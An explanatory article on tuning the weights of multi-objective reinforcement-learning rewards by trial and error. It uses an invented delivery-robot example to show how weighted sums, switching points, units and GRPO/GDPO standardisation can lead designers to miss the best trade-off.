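# Tuning the weights of a reinforcement-learning reward by trial and error, and why it can miss the best trade-off

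## Objectives, weights and trade-offs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience how to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer decides what earns reward and how much. Most practical tasks have more than one aim. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose managers want plenty of power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, but cannot get the best result on all three at once. Designers often handle such conflicts by giving each aim a weight, adding the weighted rewards into one, training the agent, and adjusting the weights until its behaviour looks acceptable. That behaviour may still be far from the best available trade-off.

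### From one reward to several

At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent is in some state (for a robot, where it is, what it carries and who stands nearby), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The agent picks its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states the aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected discounted return. This return is the sum of the rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away adds about 35 per cent of what it would add now. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Training produces one policy, ideally the one with the highest expected return.

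With a single reward, a designer can tell which of two policies is better from the same starting point by comparing their expected returns. A *multi-objective Markov decision process* replaces the single reward with a list of at least two numbers, one for each objective, and keeps everything else the same. An objective is one thing the designer cares about, measured separately, such as speed or safety. Hayes and colleagues use the same definition as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that returns the list.

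We add up these lists entry by entry, with the same discounting and averaging as before, to get the policy's *value vector*, V, which shows what the policy achieves on average on each objective. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that one policy can have the higher value on one objective and the lower value on another. We then cannot tell from the vectors alone which policy is better, so we also need information about priorities.

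### A delivery robot with five policies

In an invented example, a warehouse owner buys a delivery robot and an engineer has to train it. The two objectives are deliveries per hour and gentleness towards goods and people, which is scored from 0 to 10. The table lists five policies that training could produce. Its last two columns depend on the owner's preferences.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Gentleness | Owner's utility | Utility loss |
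|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| P2 | 9 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| P3 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| P4 | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 0 |
| P5 | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 0.5 |

For instance, the value vector of P2 is (9, 4). These numbers are hourly averages, while the theory uses discounted sums. For a robot that works at a steady pace, the two differ by the same factor on both objectives, so every comparison gives the same result with either measure.

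Some policies can be ruled out without asking the owner. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If training could also produce a policy with the vector (6, 6), P3 would dominate it, and no owner who likes both speed and gentleness would want the dominated policy. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so doing better than one of them on any objective means doing worse on another. Assume that P1 to P5 make up the whole front. From P1 to P5, gentleness rises and deliveries fall, with more deliveries lost per point of gentleness at each step. The step from P1 to P2 adds four points of gentleness and loses one delivery per hour, while the step from P4 to P5 adds one point and loses four deliveries per hour.

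Choosing among the five policies requires the owner's *utility*, meaning how good an outcome is for the people the system serves, whether or not anyone has written it down. Roijers and colleagues say that the function that turns a value vector into a single judgement may exist only in the user's mind, but that choosing one policy implies some such judgement took place. Suppose the warehouse owner's utility is 0.3 times deliveries plus 0.7 times gentleness. P4 then scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5, the highest of the five. With these weights, a point of gentleness is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, deliveries per hour. Moving from P3 to P4 loses three deliveries per hour but gains two points of gentleness, so utility rises. Going on to P5 loses four more deliveries for a single point, which lowers utility.

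Oddly, P5, a robot that never delivers anything, scores as high as P3 under this formula. A real owner would probably object, which would show that their true utility is not a plain sum like this one. The formula is treated as correct here because that makes the engineer's task as easy as possible.

A weighted sum also avoids a choice between two ways of judging a policy. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish the utility of an average outcome from the average utility of single outcomes. A company that processes videos in bulk can reasonably judge a policy by its average power use and delay, while a patient goes through a treatment once and cares about how that one course turns out. For many kinds of utility the two standards favour different policies, but Mertens and colleagues note that they always agree when utility is a weighted sum. So the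 owner can judge the robot by its hourly averages without losing anything.

For one owner and one accepted policy, *utility loss* is the utility of the best available policy minus the utility of the accepted one. The loss is 7.5 − 7.0 = 0.5 if the engineer accepts P3, and 4.5 if the engineer accepts P1, which is more than half of the best available utility. Researchers also measure utility loss for whole sets of policies. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) distinguishes the maximum utility loss, which is the largest loss over all the utility functions a future user might have, from the expected utility loss, which is the average over them.

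### Weightings

The engineer knows none of the owner's numbers and has to choose a *weighting* anyway: a complete set of weights, one for each objective. By convention the weights are positive and sum to 1, which only fixes the scale, since weights of 3 and 7 would rank the policies exactly as 0.3 and 0.7 do. Multiplying each objective's value by its weight and adding up gives the *weighted sum*, or linear scalarisation:

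w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

where d is the number of objectives. Each weight states how much one unit of its objective adds to the total. Sometimes the world supplies the weights. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine in which each objective is the quantity of one mineral, so that the weights are simply the market prices per kilo. Nobody quotes a market price for gentleness.

Different weightings select different policies. If the engineer puts 0.9 on deliveries and 0.1 on gentleness, P1 has the highest weighted sum, at 9.0. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 select P2, equal weights select P3, the owner's weights of 0.3 and 0.7 select P4, and 0.1 and 0.9 select P5. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every possible weighting. For the robot, the set must include all five policies, because each is the only best policy for some weighting. In other problems the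 set can be smaller than the Pareto front, because the front may include policies that no weighting selects. Researchers sometimes make this set the target of training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) aims to approximate it for trucks that have to balance safety, travel time and energy use, so that one system can serve users with different priorities.

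In the example, a weighted sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 describes what the owner wants, and a weighted sum with weights the engineer picks is the reward on which the robot trains. Because the owner's utility happens to be a weighted sum, a correct weighting exists, and an engineer who found it by chance would get P4.

### Why one number at all

Designers merge the separate objectives before training because of how the standard algorithms work. These algorithms estimate how much return each action leads to and favour the action with the largest estimate. If the estimates are vectors, and neither of two vectors dominates the other, then neither is larger. The algorithms also build their estimates recursively, using the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This recursion requires the total return to be a sum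 of the discounted rewards from each step.

A weighted sum meets both requirements. Suppose the robot receives the reward vector (2, 1) and then (0, 3), with γ = 0.9 and equal weights. Summing first gives (2, 1 + 0.9 × 3) = (2, 3.7), and weighting that vector gives 2.85. Weighting first turns the two rewards into 1.5 and 1.5, and their discounted sum is 1.5 + 1.35 = 2.85. Roijers and colleagues prove the general case. The engineer can therefore convert the vector to a single number at every step and use that number as the reward for an ordinary algorithm, which will then be maximising w·V for the whole run.

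Other ways of combining objectives lack this property. Vamplew and Foale use a utility equal to the lower of the two objectives' totals, as a simple stand-in for fairness between them. Without discounting, an agent that earns (4, 0) and then (0, 4) has totals of (4, 4) and a utility of 4. Taking the minimum at each step instead gives 0 both times, so an algorithm trained on those minima would assign this good run a value of 0.

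Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, called the weighted sum the most common way to combine objectives and attributed this to its simplicity. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective agents, gives the same explanation for its continued use. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed seven methods, including their own, and found a weighted sum at the core of each. One of the seven looks different because it maximises one objective while holding the others above set limits. However, the algorithm enforces those limits through multipliers that it adjusts during training, and these multipliers act as weights.

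The robot example again favours the engineer by assuming that training on a weighting always finds the policy with the highest weighted sum. Real training is less reliable, perhaps partly because the objectives are merged. When an action helps one objective and hurts another, the two signals cancel in the sum, leaving the algorithm little to learn from. On simulated control tasks, Ambadkar and colleagues found that the objectives pushed the policy in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. Merging the objectives early removed up to 65 per cent of the learning signal in their experiments. A disappointing policy can therefore come from poor training as well as from poor weights.

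There is a more ambitious defence of the single number, the *reward hypothesis* of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what one would have to mean. In their account a goal is a preference between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. A scalar reward computed from the latest step can express the goal exactly when the preference meets five conditions:

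- it ranks any two options, if only as equally good;
- it never runs in a circle;
- it does not change when both options are mixed with the same third one;
- for any three options in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one;
- putting the same experience in front of two histories shrinks the preference between them by a fixed discount, or leaves it as it was.

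Bowling and colleagues themselves raise the objection that some tasks have several objectives, such as an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. They answer that a scalar reward is enough if the designer's preferences about the taxi satisfy the conditions. Critics deny that one may simply assume the conditions hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a scalar reward rules out from the start any goals that can't be compared or lack a common measure. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to a paper by David Silver, Sutton and others, which had noted that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They agree, but raise the more practical objection that a linear weighting restricts which solutions the agent can find.

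This dispute matters little for the warehouse robot, because the owner's utility is a weighted sum and a scalar reward can therefore capture it exactly. The hypothesis is only that such a reward exists, which doesn't help an engineer find it.

Asking the owner for the weights works less well than one might expect. Roijers and colleagues observe that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than picking from actual alternatives. Decision analysts therefore show their clients the options before asking for preferences. The owner might have no idea how many deliveries a point of gentleness is worth and still choose P4 without hesitation on seeing the table. But the engineer has no table to show, because filling in each row requires picking a weighting, training the robot on it and measuring what it does.

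## How designers tune reward weights

Without a table of policies to choose from, most designers look for weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues describe this process for the reservoir with the hydroelectric plant. The designer assigns a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power output at each time step, and a negative reward for each time step in which farmers get less water than they need. The designer then trains an agent on the total and adjusts the numbers until the resulting policy runs the dam acceptably.

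### The steps of the loop

This *tuning loop* starts with a list of the events that matter. Anything left off the list has no effect on the reward. Hayes and colleagues mention that people also want a navigable lake, but an agent whose reward covers only floods, power and irrigation gets no reward for keeping the lake navigable.

The designer then gives each event a number, which acts as a weight. Suppose a flood subtracts 1,000 points and each time step of unmet irrigation demand subtracts 1. One flood then counts as exactly as bad as 1,000 time steps of unmet demand, even if the water authority would disagree. This ratio matters a lot because the operators have to store water in winter and spring to release it in the irrigation season, and a fuller lake floods more easily. People can choose such numbers quite casually. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward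 Design* (2023), listened to experts as they designed rewards for an agent that had to find food and water in a small grid. One expert set the worst state at −1, the best at 1 and a middling one at −0.25, and gave the remaining state "some arbitrary small value".

After training, the designer needs something other than the total reward to judge the policy, because totals computed with different weights aren't comparable. P1 earns 9.0 under weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while P2 earns only 7.5 under weights of 0.7 and 0.3, yet the warehouse owner would much rather have P2. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that designers typically use a separate performance measure, which may be an explicit formula or just their own impression.

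If the policy falls short, the designer changes the weights, and perhaps the list of events too, and trains again. The designer stops tuning when a policy meets a standard called the *acceptance threshold*, which designers often leave unstated.

The warehouse engineer starts with weights of 0.9 for deliveries and 0.1 for gentleness, since the owner bought the robot to move goods. Training gives P1, which makes ten deliveries an hour and scores 0 for gentleness. That is too rough, so the engineer tries 0.7 and 0.3 and gets P2, which makes nine deliveries an hour and scores 4. This meets the engineer's target of at least 4 for gentleness, so the engineer stops tuning after two trainings. P2 leaves the owner with a utility loss of 2.0, but the engineer cannot tell, because they never trained P3 or P4.

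Hayes and colleagues object that the loop is semi-blind and keeps the people who should decide from making well-informed trade-offs. They also object that it makes the agent's decisions harder to explain, cannot handle every kind of preference, and requires retraining or updating the agent whenever preferences change.

### How common the practice is

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and asked some of the researchers about their rewards. Researchers explained the reward design for eight of the publications, and in all eight cases they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent learned a satisfactory policy. Two years later, Booth and colleagues asked 24 expert practitioners about the last reward function they had designed, and 92 per cent said they had used trial and error.

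These are small samples, and Knox worked on both papers. Knox and colleagues suspect that the practice is also widespread outside driving, but they base this on informal conversations. The 92 per cent also covers more than tuning weights, since a designer with a single objective may, for example, add small rewards by trial and error until the agent learns faster. The eight driving papers are closer to the engineer's situation.

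More recent papers describe the practice as normal. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most practitioners rely on trial and error. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, call the manual design of robot rewards "slow, brittle, and dominated by trial-and-error". Both papers cite Booth and colleagues when they say this, so they show what researchers believe about their field but don't add a new count.

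### Recent examples

Rewards for walking robots often have far more terms than the warehouse robot's two. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 16 for a small humanoid. Their weights include 2.0 for matching the commanded walking speed, −5.0 for tilting the body and −0.000025 for accelerating the joints. The last weight is probably so small because joint accelerations are large numbers, so the weights alone don't show the designer's priorities. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that rewards for humanoids have often had 20 or more terms, and uses fewer.

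Lee and colleagues explain why these weights are hard to balance. To push a heavy object, a humanoid must walk up to it without falling over, make contact and then push smoothly. Too much weight on any one of these destabilises the behaviour. If the reward comes mainly from the object reaching its target, the robot may learn to throw it. Some teams now use software to adjust the weights, as *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) does for a four-legged robot.

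Teams that train language models tune weights in a similar way. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) studies models that answer in other languages from evidence in English. Its reward has one component for using the right language and two for how well the evidence supports the answer, each scored between 0 and 1. The team first gave all three components a weight of 1, then lowered the language weight to 0.5 so that this component would not dominate early training and reduce the model's use of evidence. It kept that value for all experiments.

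In *Think Right* (2025), the team changed the form of the reward. Their first experiment favoured shorter answers, but accuracy dropped along with length, so they added a partial bonus for answers longer than the median. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, more systematically compares models trained with four weights on brevity, from 1.0 down to 0.25, so readers can compare the trade-offs.

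### Checking a coefficient on saved behaviour

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model earned a score between 0 and 1, called F1, for how closely its answer matched the reference answer. In some experiments they added a bonus for finding useful evidence along the way:

reward = F1 + α × retrieval progress

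Retrieval progress also lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.25, the bonus cannot exceed 0.25, so a fully correct answer always earns more reward than a fully wrong one.

Before training any model on this reward, Huang and colleagues tried five values of α on 3,840 saved trajectories (five attempts at each of 768 questions). For each value, they compared attempts at the same question and counted how often the bonus moved one with a lower F1 score ahead of one with a higher score. Suppose one attempt has an F1 of 0.6 and no retrieval progress, while another has an F1 of 0.5 and full progress. With α = 0.05, the first attempt still gets the higher reward (0.6 against 0.55), but with α = 0.25 the second does (0.75 against 0.6).

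They measured progress in two ways. The first measure is the share of the required evidence the model has found, counting a piece only once the model also has the pieces it depends on. The second gives full credit as soon as any retrieved text contains the right answer.

| α | Pairs reversed, evidence measure | Pairs reversed, answer measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19% | 0.38% |
| 0.10 | 0.38% | 0.76% |
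| 0.25 | 0.57% | 1.49% |
| 0.50 | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| 1.00 | 1.99% | 3.90% |

Such a check needs no new training, which took 28 to 31 hours per run in this project. It shows how a coefficient would re-score things the model has already done, and it can reveal when a coefficient lets the bonus override the quality of the answers. It can't be used to find the best coefficient, because reversals only increase as α grows, and minimizing them would mean removing the bonus. Huang and colleagues chose 0.25 as a compromise, judging that a stronger push towards good searching was worth a few more reversals.

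A more serious limitation is that a model trained on the new reward will behave differently from the models that produced the records, which were trained with credit for individual searches instead of a bonus added to the total. If the new model found ways of collecting the bonus that are rare in the records, the reversal rates could be different. Huang and colleagues later trained with α at 0.25, and with the evidence measure the average F1 rose from 51.3 to 52.8 on a scale of 100. They used 0.25 for every model trained on this kind of bonus, so we know that it works but not whether 0.1 or 0.5 would have worked better.

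The check also showed that changing a coefficient can have almost no effect. The training method scores each of the five attempts at a question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When all five have the same F1, only the bonus can separate them, and the division cancels its coefficient α. If one of five wrong attempts has full retrieval progress and the other four have none, it gets a standardised score of about 1.8 and the others get about −0.45, whether α is 0.05 or 1. On such questions, a designer who lowers α to make the bonus matter less barely reduces its influence. All five attempts had the same F1 in 332 of the 768 groups, and the evidence bonus separated the attempts in 63 of those.

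A study by Muslimani and colleagues gives some idea of how far one can trust weights chosen on recorded behaviour. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips and knew which clip in each pair an expert preferred. After every change of a weight they saw the total reward for both clips, and they continued until satisfied. The researchers trained agents only after this, using the final weights.

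For the five participants who saw only the totals, the trained agents landed on the pad in 20 per cent of runs. The other six also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and their agents landed there in 63 per cent. Both figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about 20 percentage points. Still, the first group had been satisfied with their weights, and most of their agents' landings missed the pad.

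### Why designers work this way

Part of the reason is the time and hardware each trial requires. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that each pass through the loop means training an agent to convergence, roughly until it stops improving. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully training GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players, takes about ten days on a powerful graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, trying nine weightings one after another would take about three months.

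People try more weightings when each trial takes less time. The Lunar Lander participants, who never had to wait for training, adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the agreement score and 50 times without it. The experts in Booth and colleagues' hour-long sessions had to train agents and tried about four reward functions each. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different. Training has also become much faster for some robots. At 15 minutes per training run, nine weightings take a little over two hours.

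Designers can also save time by cutting the trial runs short. Ma and colleagues trained agents for 300 rounds on each candidate reward and for the full 1,500 only on the final one. Knox and colleagues suspect this is typical of trial-and-error design. If so, designers often approve a reward after watching a partly trained agent, then deploy a different policy that was trained for longer.

The preferences behind reward weights are hard to state, which makes it difficult to work out the weights before training, even though training is expensive. Ma and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that should win while showing good sportsmanship, which most people would recognise on sight but could not put into a formula. They add that users often refine their idea of a good agent only by watching agents behave.

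Driving on public roads is harder still. Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents all have a stake in these, and how much each group's interests should count varies by car and region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a utility function fits the interests of the people concerned.

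They also observe that people struggle to score a whole drive consistently but can sometimes easily tell which of two drives is better. This probably explains much of the loop's appeal, since the designer only has to judge whether the latest robot is an improvement and is good enough.

### When trial and error is proper

Knox and colleagues object in principle to changing the definition of a task so that a particular agent does better at it. But they consider trial and error appropriate for designing a *shaping reward*, an extra reward meant to help the agent learn. The engineer might give the warehouse robot a few points for every metre it moves towards the drop-off point, and adjust the number until training goes quickly. Shaping is part of the method for solving the task, so tuning it does not change the task itself, provided the designer keeps it separate from the true reward. Some forms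 of shaping are proven not to change which policies are best.

Knox and colleagues suggest another way to keep the two apart for self-driving cars. The collision penalty could start small, so that the agent doesn't simply learn to stand still, and rise to its true value during training. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* trains humanoids in a similar way, with penalties that grow as the robots last longer in each attempt. The language weight of 0.5 in *Distill Where the Student Goes* is harder to classify. The team lowered it partly to help early training, which is a reason for shaping, but it stayed at 0.5 throughout and so also affected the trade-off in the finished model.

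Knox and colleagues also consider trial and error proper when watching an agent changes the designer's understanding of the task, as long as the designer changes the reward only to match the new understanding. Suppose the engineer had shown P1 to the owner, and the owner, seeing the broken goods, had said that a point of gentleness was worth more than two deliveries. Changing the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 would then have corrected a mistake about what the owner wanted, and the next training run would have produced P4. Instead the engineer chose 0.7 and 0.3, which make a point of gentleness worth about 0.43 deliveries. Neither the engineer nor the owner had any reason to believe that figure, and the engineer kept it because the resulting robot was gentle enough.

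## What happens when a weight is changed

Suppose the owner complains that P2 still handles goods too roughly. The engineer lowers the weight on deliveries from 0.7 to 0.65, raises the weight on gentleness to 0.35, retrains, and gets P2 again. Lowering the deliveries weight further, to 0.59, produces P3, which makes two fewer deliveries an hour and scores three points more for gentleness. The two cuts were almost the same size, 0.05 and 0.06, but only the second had an effect, and the weights don't show why.

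### Switching points

If deliveries have weight w and gentleness has weight 1 − w, each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against w.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Best for w between |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | 10 − 10w | 0 and 0.2 |
| P4 | 9 − 5w | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| P3 | 7 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| P2 | 4 + 5w | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| P1 | 10w | 0.8 and 1 |

The best policy changes where two of these lines cross. P2 and P3 tie when 4 + 5w = 7, which gives w = 0.6, and the other neighbouring pairs tie at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Between these *switching points*, changing the weight doesn't affect the robot, so moving w from 0.61 to 0.79 changes nothing. Moving it from 0.59 to 0.61, however, raises deliveries from 7 to 9 and lowers gentleness from 7 to 4. This partly helps the engineer, who doesn't need to guess the owner's 0.3 exactly because any w between 0.2 and 0.4 gives P4.

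The best available weighted sum follows whichever line is highest. It falls from 10 at w = 0 to 8 at 0.2 and 7 at 0.4, stays at 7 until 0.6, then rises to 8 at 0.8 and 10 at w = 1. The curve is *piecewise linear*, meaning it is made of straight segments, and *convex*, because the slope of the highest of several straight lines never decreases from left to right. Here the slopes are −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10, each equal to the best policy's deliveries minus its gentleness. On a Pareto front, more of one objective means less of the other, so a slope that never decreases means that raising w never selects a policy with fewer deliveries, as long as training always finds the best policy. But the engineer cannot tell from the size of the increase in w how much deliveries will change.

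A switch is hard to see in the total reward because the curve has no jumps. Between w = 0.59 and w = 0.61, the best weighted sum rises only from 7 to 7.05, although the robot loses three of its seven points of gentleness. The sum rises more, from 7.05 to 7.95, between 0.61 and 0.79, where the robot's behavior doesn't change.

### Doubling a reward

Hayes and colleagues describe a designer who wants an agent in a power system to double its average output. They warn that doubling the reward for power may not achieve this, because outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights.

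In the robot example, such a guess can be far off. Weights of 3 on deliveries and 7 on gentleness select P4, which makes 4 deliveries an hour. Doubling the delivery weight to 6 (w = 0.46) raises deliveries to 7 an hour, and doubling it again to 12 (w = 0.63) raises them to 9. A third doubling changes nothing. A fourth adds one delivery an hour and removes the last four points of gentleness. No weighting exactly doubles P4's output, because none of the five policies makes eight deliveries an hour.

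Each switch between neighbouring policies depends on how much of one objective is lost for each unit gained of the other. Going from P3 to P2 gains two deliveries and loses three points of gentleness, so it raises the reward only when a delivery counts for more than 3/2 = 1.5 points. The corresponding ratios for the other switches are 0.25, 0.67 and 4. The engineer would need these ratios to predict the effect of a new weight, but can't calculate them without the table of policies, which the engineer doesn't have.

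In real systems, even specialists can find the rates hard to work out. Hayes and colleagues describe wind farms in which turning the upstream turbines slightly away from the wind helps those behind them but strains the machinery. Operators often use their own expertise to weight power against strain, but how control actions affect future maintenance costs is still an open problem.

For the non-linear response, Hayes and colleagues cite Van Moffaert, Brys and colleagues (2014). *A Novel Adaptive Weight Selection Algorithm for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies systems of several learning agents. Each agent learns from a weighted sum of its own rewards, but the designer cares about how the whole system behaves, so the weights affect the result less directly.

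### Units

A weight sets how much one unit of an objective adds to the weighted sum, so its effect depends on the unit. Suppose the engineer keeps the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but scores gentleness from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 10. P2 now has the vector (9, 40) and a weighted sum of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 40 = 18.3. The sum is 29.8 for P4 and 30 for P5, so training produces P5, the robot that never delivers anything, even though the weight on deliveries is still more than twice the weight on gentleness.

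On the old scale these weights would be 0.7 and 3, so w would be 0.19, just below the first switching point. The engineer would have to divide the gentleness weight by ten to get P2 back.

The engineer could rescale each objective so that its worst possible value is 0 and its best is 1. That removes the arbitrary choice between 10 and 100, but it requires knowing the best and worst values before training. The engineer must also still decide how much the full range of one objective is worth compared with the full range of the other.

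### Evenly spaced weights

An engineer with time for nine training runs might try w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. With gentleness scored from 0 to 10, the runs would find all five policies, because the switching points in this invented example happen to be evenly spaced. With gentleness scored from 0 to 100, the switching points move to 0.71, 0.87, 0.94 and 0.98. Seven of the nine runs then produce P5, one produces P4, one produces P3, and none produces P1 or P2.

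Engineers had noticed this unevenness long before it became a concern in reinforcement learning. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained it for optimisation in general. It occurs even when every trade-off on the front can be reached with some weighting. A weighting selects the point where the slope of the front matches the ratio of the weights, so changing the weight selects a point with a different slope. Where the slope changes slowly along the front, a small change in the weight moves the selected point a long way.

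Suppose the robot could make any number of deliveries D from 0 to 10, including fractions, and the best gentleness available at each D were 10 − D²/10. Increasing D slightly adds w to the weighted sum per extra delivery and subtracts (1 − w) × D/5 through lost gentleness. The weighted sum is largest where these two amounts are equal, at D = 5w/(1 − w), or at D = 10 if the formula gives a higher number.

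| w | Deliveries per hour | Gentleness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.7 deliveries, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 2.5, and every weight from 0.7 upwards gives the same reckless robot. To get robots with 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 deliveries, the engineer would need weights of 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67. Das and Dennis also worked backwards from points to weights. They assumed various shapes for the front and computed which weights would give evenly spread points. These weights were often very uneven. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, estimate how fast the selected point moves as the weight changes, which they call "traversal speed", and use the estimates to choose better weights.

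### How much a weight counts during training

Everything so far assumes that training finds the best policy for the given weights. In practice, training proceeds in small steps, and an objective's influence on each step depends on both its weight and how much its reward varies.

Many teams, including Huang and colleagues in their search experiments, train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO adds up the weighted rewards for each answer, then standardises the total within a group of answers to the same question to get the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. An objective's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores within the group, so an objective on which all the answers score the same has no influence, whatever its weight.

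Suppose half the answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, so the standard deviation is 0.5. A style score is 0.75 for half the answers and 0.85 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With both weights at 1, correctness has ten times the influence of style. A correct answer in poor style earns 1.75, and a wrong answer in good style earns 0.85. The wrong answer would score higher only if the designer raised the style weight above 10. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, warns that a reward with high variance can dominate even when the designer has given the others substantial weight.

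The GDPO method changes the order of the calculation by standardising each reward separately within the group before weighting and adding them. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. Correctness and style now both have a standard deviation of 1 before weighting, so equal weights give them equal influence. The scoring scale no longer matters either, because scoring an objective from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 multiplies both its scores and their standard deviation by ten, which leaves the standardised values unchanged.

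But a weight then no longer determines by itself how much one unit of an objective is worth. That depends on the weight divided by the standard deviation, which differs between questions and changes as the model learns. Even a designer who knew the owner's true weights of 0.3 and 0.7 could not expect to get the owner's preferred trade-off by entering them into GDPO.

*GDPO* gives a different reason for the change. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first answer gets neither reward and the second gets one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. GRPO gives the same advantages if the second answer gets both rewards, although getting both is clearly better than getting one. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case.

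In tests on calling software tools, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. It formatted 80.7 per cent of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. The team also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes) and tested each on five sets of problems. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so it did not outperform GRPO as consistently as the paper claims.

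### Cutting a weight to a quarter

Even when the rewards had equal influence, the effects of changing their weights were not predictable. *GDPO* kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, with four weights on brevity. In the first version, any answer within the length limit earned the brevity reward, while in the second, only correct answers within the limit earned it. The table gives the percentage of overlong answers on AIME, a hard American school competition. Before this training, 85.6 per cent of answers were overlong.

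| Weight on brevity | GRPO, any answer | GDPO, any answer | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 31.9 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 43.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 51.2 | 32.8 |

In the first version, halving the weight had almost no effect. The competition has 30 problems a year and the team sampled 16 answers to each, so a difference of 0.4 percentage points is about two answers. Only the cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. *GDPO*'s explanation is that a model can learn to write short answers much more easily than correct ones, so it gets the brevity reward first, almost regardless of the weight.

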